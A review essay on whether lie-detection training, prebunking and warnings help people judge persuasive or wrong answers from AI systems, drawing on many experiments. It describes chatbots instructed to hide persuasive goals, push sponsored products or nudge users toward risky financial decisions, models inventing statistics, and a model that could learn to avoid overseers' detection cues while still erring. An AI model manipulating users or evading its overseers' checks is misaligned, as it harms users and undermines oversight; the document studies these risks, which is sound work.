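If the cues are weak, an interviewer can try to make them stronger, which Hartwig and Bond recommend over giving people better lists of cues. *An evaluation of cognitive lie detection training* describes a course based on the idea that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Interviewers learn to add to that effort, for instance by asking a suspect to tell the story in reverse order. Someone who is already working hard to keep a false story consistent should have more trouble with the extra task. Levine is sceptical because the method still depends on liars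 showing their effort in some recognizable way.

He thinks questions about the content of what people say work better, and cites a trial by Ormerod and Dando (2014) at international airports. Security agents spent two weeks learning either to look for suspicious behaviour or to question passengers about their accounts. The researchers then sent mock passengers through security. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents who questioned passengers caught about two-thirds.

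This difference is far larger than any that a list of cues has produced in the laboratory. A full comparison would also need the share of genuine passengers each group wrongly suspected. Still, questioning let the agents obtain new information, which viewers of a recording cannot do.

### When the speaker is an AI

A written answer has no face or voice, so an overseer can't use most of what these courses teach. This matters little, because non-verbal and vocal cues perform poorly. The more serious problem is that verbal content cues, which did best in Hauch and colleagues' review, depend on how human memory works. Someone who lies about having had an operation would have to make up details such as what the nurse said and what the ward looked like, and often leaves them out.

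A language model can easily invent details to support a wrong answer, as the made-up statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. A course that taught overseers to treat rich detail and logical structure as signs of truth could therefore make them accept more wrong answers from an AI.

Human lies can contain a lot of true detail. In *Guidance to detect deception with the Aberdeen Report Judgment Scales*, Sporer, Masip and Cramer (2014) trained people to judge transcripts using a set of verbal content criteria. Some speakers truthfully described their own misdeeds, while others described misdeeds they had committed but blamed them on someone else. Much of a liar's account could therefore come from a real memory, even though its central claim was false. An AI's answer can likewise contain ten correct steps and one wrong one that changes the conclusion.

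Lie detection also has a different target from AI oversight. In this research, a statement counts as true if the speaker is being honest. A witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car is telling the truth in this sense, so a perfect lie detector would clear him. According to Levine, most cue research assumes that lying involves a different state of mind from honesty, such as guilt, fear or greater mental effort, and that this state shows in behaviour. A person who is honestly mistaken isn't in that state. A language model can likewise give a wrong answer without aiming to deceive, and then there is no deception to detect.

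A model can also mislead on purpose, as Claude did when Liu and colleagues told it to steer people towards wrong answers. But research on human guilt and effort gives no reason to expect a model's text to show the same signs of lying as a person's.

An employer could instead look for cues in the AI's own output by comparing answers known to be right with answers known to be wrong. The 2005 experiments suggest that this approach is the most likely to work, since training helped there only when the cues came from the material people would judge. They also suggest that the cues would need retesting for every new model or task. If developers then trained the model on the approval of overseers taught these cues, it could learn to avoid the cues while still making the mistakes.

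It isn't clear how far people's tendency to believe what they're told carries over to AI. Politeness should matter less, since rejecting a chatbot's answer doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but the habit of taking statements at face value may well remain. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a further analysis in which people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't. Bond summarized the result as "deception judgments depend more on the liar than the judge". A language model resembles a speaker who always seems credible, so teaching people about nervous liars won't help them with it.

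Questioning transfers better to AI models, with one change. There is little reason to think that asking a model to repeat its argument backwards would expose a falsehood, because the method relies on the strain of keeping up a lie. But an overseer can ask for something specific enough to check, such as the paragraph that contains a quotation. The reply may be as wrong as the first answer, so the overseer still has to check the document.

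## Teaching manipulation techniques in advance

Inoculation, or prebunking, shows trainees a weak sample of manipulation and explains what is wrong with it before they encounter real attempts. Because it teaches them to recognize tricks in a message rather than signs of lying in a speaker, it is a better fit than most lie-detection courses for people who judge an AI's written answers. Psychologists disagree about whether it improves people's judgement or mainly makes them distrust everything they read.

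### From one belief to general techniques

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the early 1960s, partly as a defence against brainwashing. He worked with beliefs that almost everyone held and hardly anyone had needed to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that McGuire's participants held on to a belief better under a strong attack if they had first seen weakened arguments against it than if they had seen only supporting statements or nothing.

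A typical inoculation has three parts. The threat is a warning that someone may try to change the trainees' minds, which gives them a reason to prepare. The weakened example is an attack too weak to convince them. The refutation explains why the attack fails, and in "active" versions the trainees produce it themselves. To protect the belief about toothbrushing, a trainer might warn people that they will soon read an article against it, mention the claim that frequent brushing damages teeth, and give the evidence against that claim.

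Szabó and colleagues ran a modern version with 65 participants. People rated how certain they were of a true health claim, received some form of preparation, and rated the claim again. They then read a five-paragraph attack on it that used a professional style and misused citations, and gave a final rating. After the researchers adjusted for how easily each person was swayed to begin with, people resisted the attack better after practising refutations with a chatbot than after reading about the topic or writing refutations alone.

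The attacks in this experiment closely resemble persuasive wrong answers from an AI. But the participants started with the right belief and only had to keep it, whereas an overseer often doesn't know the right answer. The experiment also included no sound arguments for changing one's mind, so participants could have scored perfectly by ignoring everything they read.

Preparing people for one argument at a time is also slow, and trainers can't predict every false claim, so researchers have moved to teaching the techniques that many false claims share. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed the best-known course of this kind, hoped in 2019 for a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation".

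### A game and five videos

Their course is Bad News, a free browser game that over a million people have played. Players act as someone who spreads misinformation and tries to gain followers while staying credible. The game shows them posts that look like tweets and lets them choose what to do next. It rewards manipulative techniques and nudges players back toward manipulation when they behave honestly. Players can earn six badges, one each for discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling (provoking outrage on purpose).

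Videos are a quicker way to teach people to recognize manipulation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos, each about 90 seconds long. They cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers about a technique and demonstrates it with a harmless example. The one on false dichotomies uses a *Star Wars* scene in which a character says that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy.

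In six randomized experiments with about 6,500 people, those who watched a video explaining a manipulation technique became better at recognizing the technique and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then showed videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, viewers answered one question about which technique a made-up headline used. They answered correctly about five percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the advertisement.

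This is a respectable result for a short advertisement, but it measures whether viewers recognize manipulation techniques. The laboratory posts were also made up and differed in whether they used manipulation. A viewer could do well on both tests without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Distrust among the game's players

Early tests of Bad News focused on false items. In the first, from 2019, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before it. Basol and colleagues (2020) added a control group that played Tetris. They had participants rate 18 false tweets and three true ones, but left the true ones out of the published analysis. The focus on false items persists in *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Its two main outcomes are how credible people find misleading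 content and how likely they are to share it.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Their ROC analysis showed that, where the true and false items were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart but rated more of both as false.

*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists results study by study. The table below gives some of them, including two experiments by Maertens and colleagues (2021) and one by Iyengar and colleagues (2023) with Indian participants. The figures are changes from the pre-game test to the post-game test, in standard deviations.

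| Experiment with Bad News | Participants | Gain in discrimination | Shift towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) | about 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues (2020) | 198 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.47 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), experiment 1 | 118 | 0.12 (not significant) | 1.40 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), experiment 2 | 110 | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.87 |
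| Iyengar and colleagues (2023) | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Part of the shift would have happened without the game. In the first Maertens experiment, the control group moved 0.55 towards "false", perhaps because they were rating items for a second time, but the players moved much further.

The 2019 experiment found that players became better at telling true headlines from false ones, but Seabrooke and colleagues think this was because of the headlines it used. The true ones reported heavily covered events, and players rated them close to the top of the scale from the start. The experimenters had invented the false ones. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will still be sure of a famous event, so their ratings drop mostly for the invented headlines, which looks like an improvement in telling true from false.

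Four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated Basol's experiment with more true items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 353 participants, who each rated 24 false and eight true tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. All four teams found, as Basol had, that Bad News lowered belief in false tweets. It also lowered belief in true tweets almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false ones.

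One team found a slightly larger drop for false tweets, but the difference disappeared when the teams combined their data. The ROC curves for players before and after the game were nearly identical. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discrimination than if it had one. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that players may only have started using the rating scale more strictly, without changing their beliefs.

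The Indian experiment was harder to dismiss, because it found a sizeable gain and its true headlines weren't famous. But all of Iyengar's participants rated the same set of headlines before the game and a second set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. Participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones hardly changed. The area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

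This result doesn't fully explain the earlier one. If easier headlines had produced the original gain, the 74 people who saw the sets in the original order should have shown it again, but they only became somewhat more distrustful. The participants came from an online recruitment site instead of Indian universities, and the headlines were older by then, which may also matter. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

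### Why the analyses disagree

Simchon and colleagues then applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither made people more distrustful overall. Van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, two leading advocates of inoculation, are among the authors.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. In most of the experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list, players' discrimination rose a little, often too little to rule out chance. A large combined analysis can detect a small gain that most individual experiments miss, so the two sides may partly be describing the same modest effect.

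The choice of courses may help explain why one side finds growing distrust and the other doesn't, since sample size can't. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked only at two games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos. An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu and colleagues, 2023), shows how much this choice can affect the results. It covered 42 studies of many kinds of inoculation and found better discernment, although only 12 of the studies reported it. But Seabrooke and colleagues point out that, for the studies also included in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, Lu and colleagues found mostly lower belief in real news.

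In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford raises a different concern, that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. He praises the analysis and says it made him more inclined to believe that inoculation works. But if the experiments share a flaw, combining them won't remove it. He suggests, for example, that their false items might have clearer signs of being false than real misinformation does.

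If an experiment teaches people about conspiracy theories and then tests them on false posts full of conspiracy theories, they can improve by matching each post to the lesson. This would matter a lot for overseers, because the improvement might disappear on false claims that don't use the technique, or on true claims that do.

On balance, the evidence suggests that inoculation helps people slightly on material that resembles the lesson. Whether it also makes them more distrustful seems to depend on the course and the test, and the original game, Bad News, has the worst results. Some later studies added feedback exercises to Bad News and found that people became slightly better at telling reliable material from misleading material, but that improvement may have come from the practice rather than the inoculation.

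### Manipulative claims and false claims

To test whether recognizing manipulation helps people recognize falsehood, researchers need items in which the two don't always go together. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues ran such a test in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), using headlines based on real true and false news in five experiments. People inoculated against emotional manipulation got better at noticing it but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Lewandowsky was among the researchers, so the criticism did not come only from outside inoculation research.

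Discernment improved when the researchers combined the inoculation with an accuracy prompt, which reminds people to consider whether a claim is true. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers suspect that people tend to overlook accuracy when they read social media. A lesson about emotional language then gives them something else to look for, so they still need a reminder to judge accuracy.

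Overseers already know that their job is to judge whether an answer is correct, so the accuracy prompt might add little. The other half of the finding is more relevant, because it means that a course for overseers shouldn't measure its success by how well they recognize manipulation techniques.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports another narrow gain. One of its inoculations, which directed people's attention to accuracy, made participants slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgment of false statements that supported climate action, and of true statements on either side, did not change meaningfully.

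Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that other measures against misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. The study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so it can't show what an inoculation game does, although Stafford counts it as independent evidence against inoculation. It does show that any course focused mainly on falsehood risks creating blanket distrust.

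### A briefing drawn from 214,646 fact-checks

Most inoculation courses teach a few techniques that researchers chose. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead drew its techniques from 214,646 claims that 236 fact-checking organizations had reviewed in 51 languages. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics in each claim. The researchers condensed about 28,000 tactic labels into 48 strategies, then grouped those into 13 categories.

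Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. About a third distorted information, far more than fabricated it, and 30% appealed to fear. Conspiracy theories, fabrication and appeals to fear appeared together more often than expected by chance.

Figures like these can mislead someone who uses them to judge claims. Fact-checkers had rated 76% of the claims in the collection false and only 4% true, so the figures show how common each strategy is in misinformation but not whether it is less common in accurate information. Accurate news also quotes authorities and reports frightening events.

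Guo and colleagues dealt with this by adding a reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how someone communicates a claim, and doesn't show whether the claim is true. They then compared five briefings:

- no briefing
- the reminder alone
- an accuracy prompt
- the strategies alone
- the strategies and the reminder together (the full briefing)

In July 2026, 749 American adults each received one of the five. The people who learned the strategies read how common each group was and which ones tended to appear together. They also practised on three claims with feedback. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims, from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones, and the researchers had compiled the seven true ones from news outlets and official sources.

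The full briefing did not significantly improve people's judgement on average. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than with no briefing, a difference that could easily be chance. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was barely significant (p = 0.047), but this was a secondary analysis with no correction for multiple tests.

The result depended on how familiar people were with a claim's topic. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), but by only 0.04 on familiar ones. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, and so benefit more from knowing persuasion strategies.

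This is encouraging for overseers, who often judge answers on subjects they don't know well. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing might have influenced what they reported. More people also dropped out of the two groups that studied the strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the other groups), so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

Belief in true claims was nearly the same under all five briefings, at 5.08 to 5.09 points. The full briefing seems to have lowered belief only in false claims, by 0.23 points, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Blanket distrust would have lowered belief in true claims too. But people seldom mentioned the strategies when explaining their ratings. They named one in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims after the full briefing, and in 1.3% with no briefing.

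Another possible explanation is that participants picked up on differences in style, since one language model wrote all the false claims and none of the true ones. The claims were also short, with a median of 17 to 19 words. An overseer may have to judge several paragraphs of reasoning, with the same model writing both the correct and incorrect answers.

### The reminder and the attacker

Guo and colleagues gave the same five briefings to language models answering as simulated American adults, which were based on real survey responses. The models rated claims about events that happened after their training data ended. For GPT-4o-mini, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points, over five times the average gain in people. The strategies alone widened it to 1.61 and the reminder alone to 1.00. The accuracy prompt made no difference.

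Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse at the task when it received the strategies without the reminder. On false claims for which it had reported no factual knowledge, the gap fell from 0.88 points to 0.44, because its ratings of true claims dropped from 5.26 to 4.82 while its ratings of false ones didn't fall. With the reminder added, the gap grew to 1.96.

Gemini had probably treated any persuasive wording as evidence of falsehood, which counts against true claims that quote an expert or describe something alarming. The reminder corrected this mistake, but it also told the models to judge plausibility separately from style and to be sceptical only of claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. Some of the improvement may come from those instructions.

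People who learned the strategies without the reminder showed no such loss of belief in true claims. The main evidence for including the reminder in a course for humans is therefore one model's failure. Still, the reminder takes only a sentence or two, and Pennycook's participants also seemed to need the distinction it makes.

A list of effective strategies could help people who write misinformation as well as those who resist it. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims, giving it varying amounts of information about the strategies. Simulated readers without a briefing rated the believability of claims written without this information at 2.68 on average, and claims written with detailed information about which strategies go together at 2.94. Real-world false claims about the same events scored higher, at 3.13.

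The full briefing more than cancelled the attacker's gain, lowering the most believable set of generated claims to about 2.36 points, below the original score of the claims written without the strategies. But every claim in this test was false, so the result may only reflect greater suspicion. The test also had no human readers, because the researchers thought it inappropriate to show people so much deliberately persuasive false content.

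### Calm arguments for wrong answers

The techniques in Bad News are mostly those of online agitators. An AI system that wrongly concludes that a program works or that a scan is normal is unlikely to troll anyone, impersonate a celebrity or hint at a conspiracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the argument about open-access journals was calm and specific, and it cited economists and a sum of money. Even a player who had earned all six badges in Bad News would not have recognized any of the game's techniques in it.

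Guo's broader list fits such arguments better, since it includes appeals to authority, distorted information and fabricated information. Unfortunately, the techniques that are easiest to spot are the least useful for judging whether an argument is wrong. It's easy to see when an argument cites an economist, but many correct arguments do that too. Invented figures are much stronger evidence against an argument, but overseers can't tell them from real ones without checking.

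How much a visible technique reveals depends on how much more often it appears in wrong arguments than in correct ones. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and appeals to authority in 65% of its wrong arguments and 40% of its correct ones. An overseer who notices such an appeal should lower the probability that the answer is correct from 90% to about 85%:

(0.9 × 0.40) ÷ (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.65) ≈ 0.85

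If both kinds of argument appealed to authority equally often, the probability would stay at 90%. In either case, rejecting every answer that cites an authority would be a mistake, unless accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Two of the techniques in the videos, incoherent arguments and false dichotomies, are more promising to teach because they are faults in the reasoning itself. An overseer can sometimes find them by reading closely, without knowing the subject. An argument with such a fault may still reach a correct answer, but it doesn't give the overseer a reason to accept that answer. The training would not help an overseer catch a logical argument that starts from a false figure.

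Teaching people to associate falsehood with outrage and fear may also lead them to treat a measured tone as a sign that an answer is correct, which it isn't when the answer comes from an AI. A course for overseers would need to include calm arguments for wrong answers, and emotional or one-sided arguments for correct ones. The test afterwards should use similar techniques in its right and wrong answers, so that trainees can't pass by reacting to style alone.

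## Warning people about an AI's motives and errors

Forewarning means telling people that a source may try to persuade them or may be wrong, without teaching them how to resist. A warning takes only seconds to read, far less time than a course, and an employer could place one above every chat window its staff use. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some short warnings about AI roughly halved its influence and others made no measurable difference. This variation seems to come largely from what the warnings were about.

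### Four different messages

The warning "this is an AI" identifies the source. "AI makes mistakes" describes its reliability, and "an AI can be told to persuade you" describes a motive it might have. "This AI was told to argue for higher taxes" identifies an actual motive and the position the AI was told to support.

Researchers who study warnings about motives often start from persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in a 1994 consumer research paper. According to the theory, people learn over their lives who tries to persuade them, why, and how. Once they recognize an attempt, they see the remark as serving the speaker's goals, and they discount it or look for flaws in it. For example, a diner who knows that the kitchen has to sell its fish today may discount the waiter's praise for it.

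*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) explains that a warning should therefore work only if it tells people something about intent that they don't already know. For the four messages, the theory suggests roughly the following.

| Message | What it adds | Likely effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | Usually nothing, since chatbot users know | Little or none |
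| "AI makes mistakes" | A reason to doubt its competence, but no motive | No clear prediction |
| "An AI can be told to persuade you" | A possible motive | Some resistance, if people think it applies to their conversation |
| "This AI was told to argue for X" | An actual motive and its direction | Strong resistance |

### Political conversations

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a label that identifies the AI with a disclosure of its instructions. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers presented the conversations as campaign outreach. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy with facts and evidence and had instructions to hide its goal. It had no information about which warning a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments.

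One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content and a statement that they were talking to a chatbot, followed by a banner that stayed on screen throughout. The last group saw the same card, which also gave the policy the chatbot would argue for, the opening part of its instructions word for word, and a note that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. These instructions included an order not to admit that it was trying to persuade.

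Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. Yet Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make this kind of disclosure since 2 August 2026.

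People who had read the instructions said they argued with the chatbot more in their heads. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they weren't noticeably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they hadn't cut the conversation short. These results fit persuasion knowledge theory. But the researchers asked about the silent arguing after people had given their final opinion, so the study can't show that the arguing caused the smaller shift. The card also revealed the chatbot's goal, method and secrecy together, and the secrecy alone may have put people off.

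*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a vaguer warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph about language models in general. It said that the models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes. It added that people can prompt the models "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

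In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting position. Across both experiments, people who had read a warning changed their opinions 48.1% less than people who hadn't (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

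The warnings reduced movement by an average of 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than "half" might suggest. People without a warning moved 8.42 points on average. Dividing the first average by the second doesn't give 48%, because the movement without a warning differed a lot between topics and Orchinik and Rand converted each result to a percentage before averaging. In the second experiment alone, the general warning's effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

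Some participants in that experiment also learned which side the AI had instructions to argue for. Knowing the side made almost no further difference, with a reduction of 3.50 points compared with 3.23 for the general warning. Perhaps the AI's side is obvious after a message or two, but people don't consider that someone may have chosen it. If so, the British participants may have needed to know only that the chatbot had a motive, and the rest of the card may have been unnecessary. Nobody has yet compared the general warning with the full card on the same issues with the same chatbot.

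### A sales pitch and a hidden agenda

Warnings had much less effect when the AI was selling something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an eBook to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choices would have been sponsored about 20% of the time. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and 61.2% of the time when they used a chatbot instructed to push them.

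Another group read beforehand that the same kind of chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. They chose a promoted book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 points less often than the group without the warning and labels. That difference could easily be chance, though a drop of up to about 12 points would also fit the data. The measured drop is about a seventh of the chatbot's influence above the 20% baseline, a far smaller reduction than in the political experiments.

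Many people in this group also failed to say which books the chatbot had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average detection score was 17.9% without the warning and 35.1% with it, even though the labels were on the screen the whole time. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people didn't connect a product's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot's advice. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but the average detection score dropped to 9.5%.

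The warning may have added so little because shoppers already expect shops to promote things. The shoppers also had no strong reason to resist the promotion, because a sponsored book could be as good as any other. An overseer does have a reason to resist a wrong answer, so warnings may work better for overseers than they did for these shoppers.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a warning that continued throughout the conversation. 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money, while the chatbot pursued a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging them towards risky financial decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, a notice told them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a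 tagged reply highlighted the phrase that applied the pressure and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be working on the reader, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. Those with the interface also thought worse of the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that it had good intentions was 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the other group. Most of them weren't confrontational. In 40.5% of their messages they carried on without resistance, and they challenged the chatbot's claims about six times as often as its motives.

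DISARM had the largest effect of any warning here, but it would be hard to use outside the laboratory. The tags were accurate because the researchers made the chatbot plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. A real manipulator would not provide one. Smith and colleagues tried having a separate language model find the tactics from the text alone, but its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), even though they were researchers who knew the list of tactics, so an overseer with a one-paragraph warning is unlikely to identify the tactics more reliably.

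### Warnings about mistakes

When an AI is simply wrong, it has no hidden goal to expose, and the usual warning is a notice like the one OpenAI has shown its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They switched 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% with it.

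The three researchers suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their reliance much further. The students gave its advice about half the weight that people in earlier experiments gave to their advisors. The trial was also too small to exclude a sizeable effect, since the confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of switching to more than double. The notice may have failed, as the paper's title says, but the trial couldn't have shown whether it prevented mistakes, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses and nobody can say whether a student who switched was wrong to do so.

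In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot answering questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the uncertain quality of the chatbot's training data also had no significant effect on how trustworthy people considered the chatbot or how credible they considered its information.

A short notice gives people no reason to doubt anything in particular, so it might help to explain why AI goes wrong. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) did this in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They call their method source-focused inoculation because it discredits the source in advance, rather than teaching people about manipulation techniques as ordinary prebunking games and videos do. In two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article that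 ChatGPT had helped to write. The article defended trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. Participants then rated how much they agreed with similar statements.

In the first experiment, some participants had read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and can't distinguish accurate from inaccurate information. Others saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but the notice did not significantly change it. Neither significantly reduced agreement with the article's conclusions.

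The second experiment used a longer passage, which this time described the kind of fabrication readers were about to see. Readers learned that AI tools can invent "statistics, quotes or specific research studies" and attribute them to fake experts. The article then cited a nonexistent professor's claim, supposedly made at a conference that never took place, of a 30% rise in innovation and patent filings. Readers of the passage again trusted AI less, but they again didn't agree significantly less with the article.

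Spearing and colleagues think these readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. Their other results support this. A 77-word correction after the article did reduce agreement. It said that much of the article's evidence was incorrect and summarized the criticisms of the theory. The experiment did not detect more agreement with the article's conclusions among people who received both the passage and the correction than among a control group who had never read its arguments.

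The passage may have had an effect in the second experiment, where it lowered agreement by 0.25 standard deviations and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). The correction lowered agreement by 0.36 standard deviations, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Agreement with a statement about who benefits from tax cuts is partly a political opinion, so this experiment too is an imperfect test of whether people catch a factual error.

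A later preprint, *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, reports better results with 400 people and a misleading AI-written article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before seeing the article, one group read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and another read the explanation and completed an educational activity. Both groups trusted AI less afterwards, and the article changed their beliefs less than it did for people who had received no preparation. The effects were larger with the activity, though the article still had some influence. Active practice may therefore work better than reading alone, and the reading-only version may have failed in the earlier experiments partly because of the topic.

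### When the AI is right

None of the experiments that reduced an AI's influence compared correct arguments with wrong ones. In the political studies, the questions had no correct answer. In the DISARM study and the experiments on misleading articles, the AI was always wrong. A warning that halves people's movement towards false conclusions may therefore have the same effect when the conclusions are true.

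To see how that would affect accuracy, suppose people answer 70% of two-option questions correctly on their own. Their accuracy rises to 88% when an AI argues for the right option and falls to 54% when it argues for the wrong one. Suppose also that a warning halves the AI's influence in both directions.

| Questions answered correctly | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the right option | 88% | 79% |
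| AI argues for the wrong option | 54% | 62% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 85% | 77% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 30% of the time | 64% | 67% |

With these numbers the warning does more harm than good whenever the AI is right more than about 47% of the time.

Orchinik and Rand partly concede this. They write that the issues they studied typically have reasonable arguments on both sides, that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, and that future research should examine persuasion for good ends. They want people to become more discerning, not just more sceptical. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the problem for governments, which might use chatbots to inform the public and would have less influence and a worse reputation if they were honest about their aims. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine how their passage affects responses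 to accurate information from an AI, because they used only misleading articles.

Orchinik and Rand's warnings lowered general trust in AI by only 0.83 points out of 100, a drop that could be chance. They take this as a sign that the warnings' effect was at least partly specific to political persuasion, rather than blanket distrust of AI. But trust in AI and reliance on it don't always change together. In Spearing's first experiment, trust fell with no detectable change in what people took from the article.

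By the end of the DISARM study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation to everyone, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used the interface. Lower trust may be a reasonable response to a manipulative chatbot, but people would presumably bring it to conversations with honest ones too.

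### Labels on accurate information

Some direct evidence exists on how warnings affect people's response to accurate material, but nearly all of it concerns labels that identify content as AI-generated, which give people the least information about motives. In an experiment that Long (2025) presented as a conference poster, 1,500 American adults saw four real social media posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, on subjects such as antibiotic use and preventing skin cancer. Long randomly varied whether people were told that AI had edited or generated the posts, and when. Disclosing the use of AI made participants see the posts as less credible and the agency as less trustworthy. When the disclosure came with the post, people also learned less from it. Because the posts were accurate, the disclosure did not protect people from any false information.

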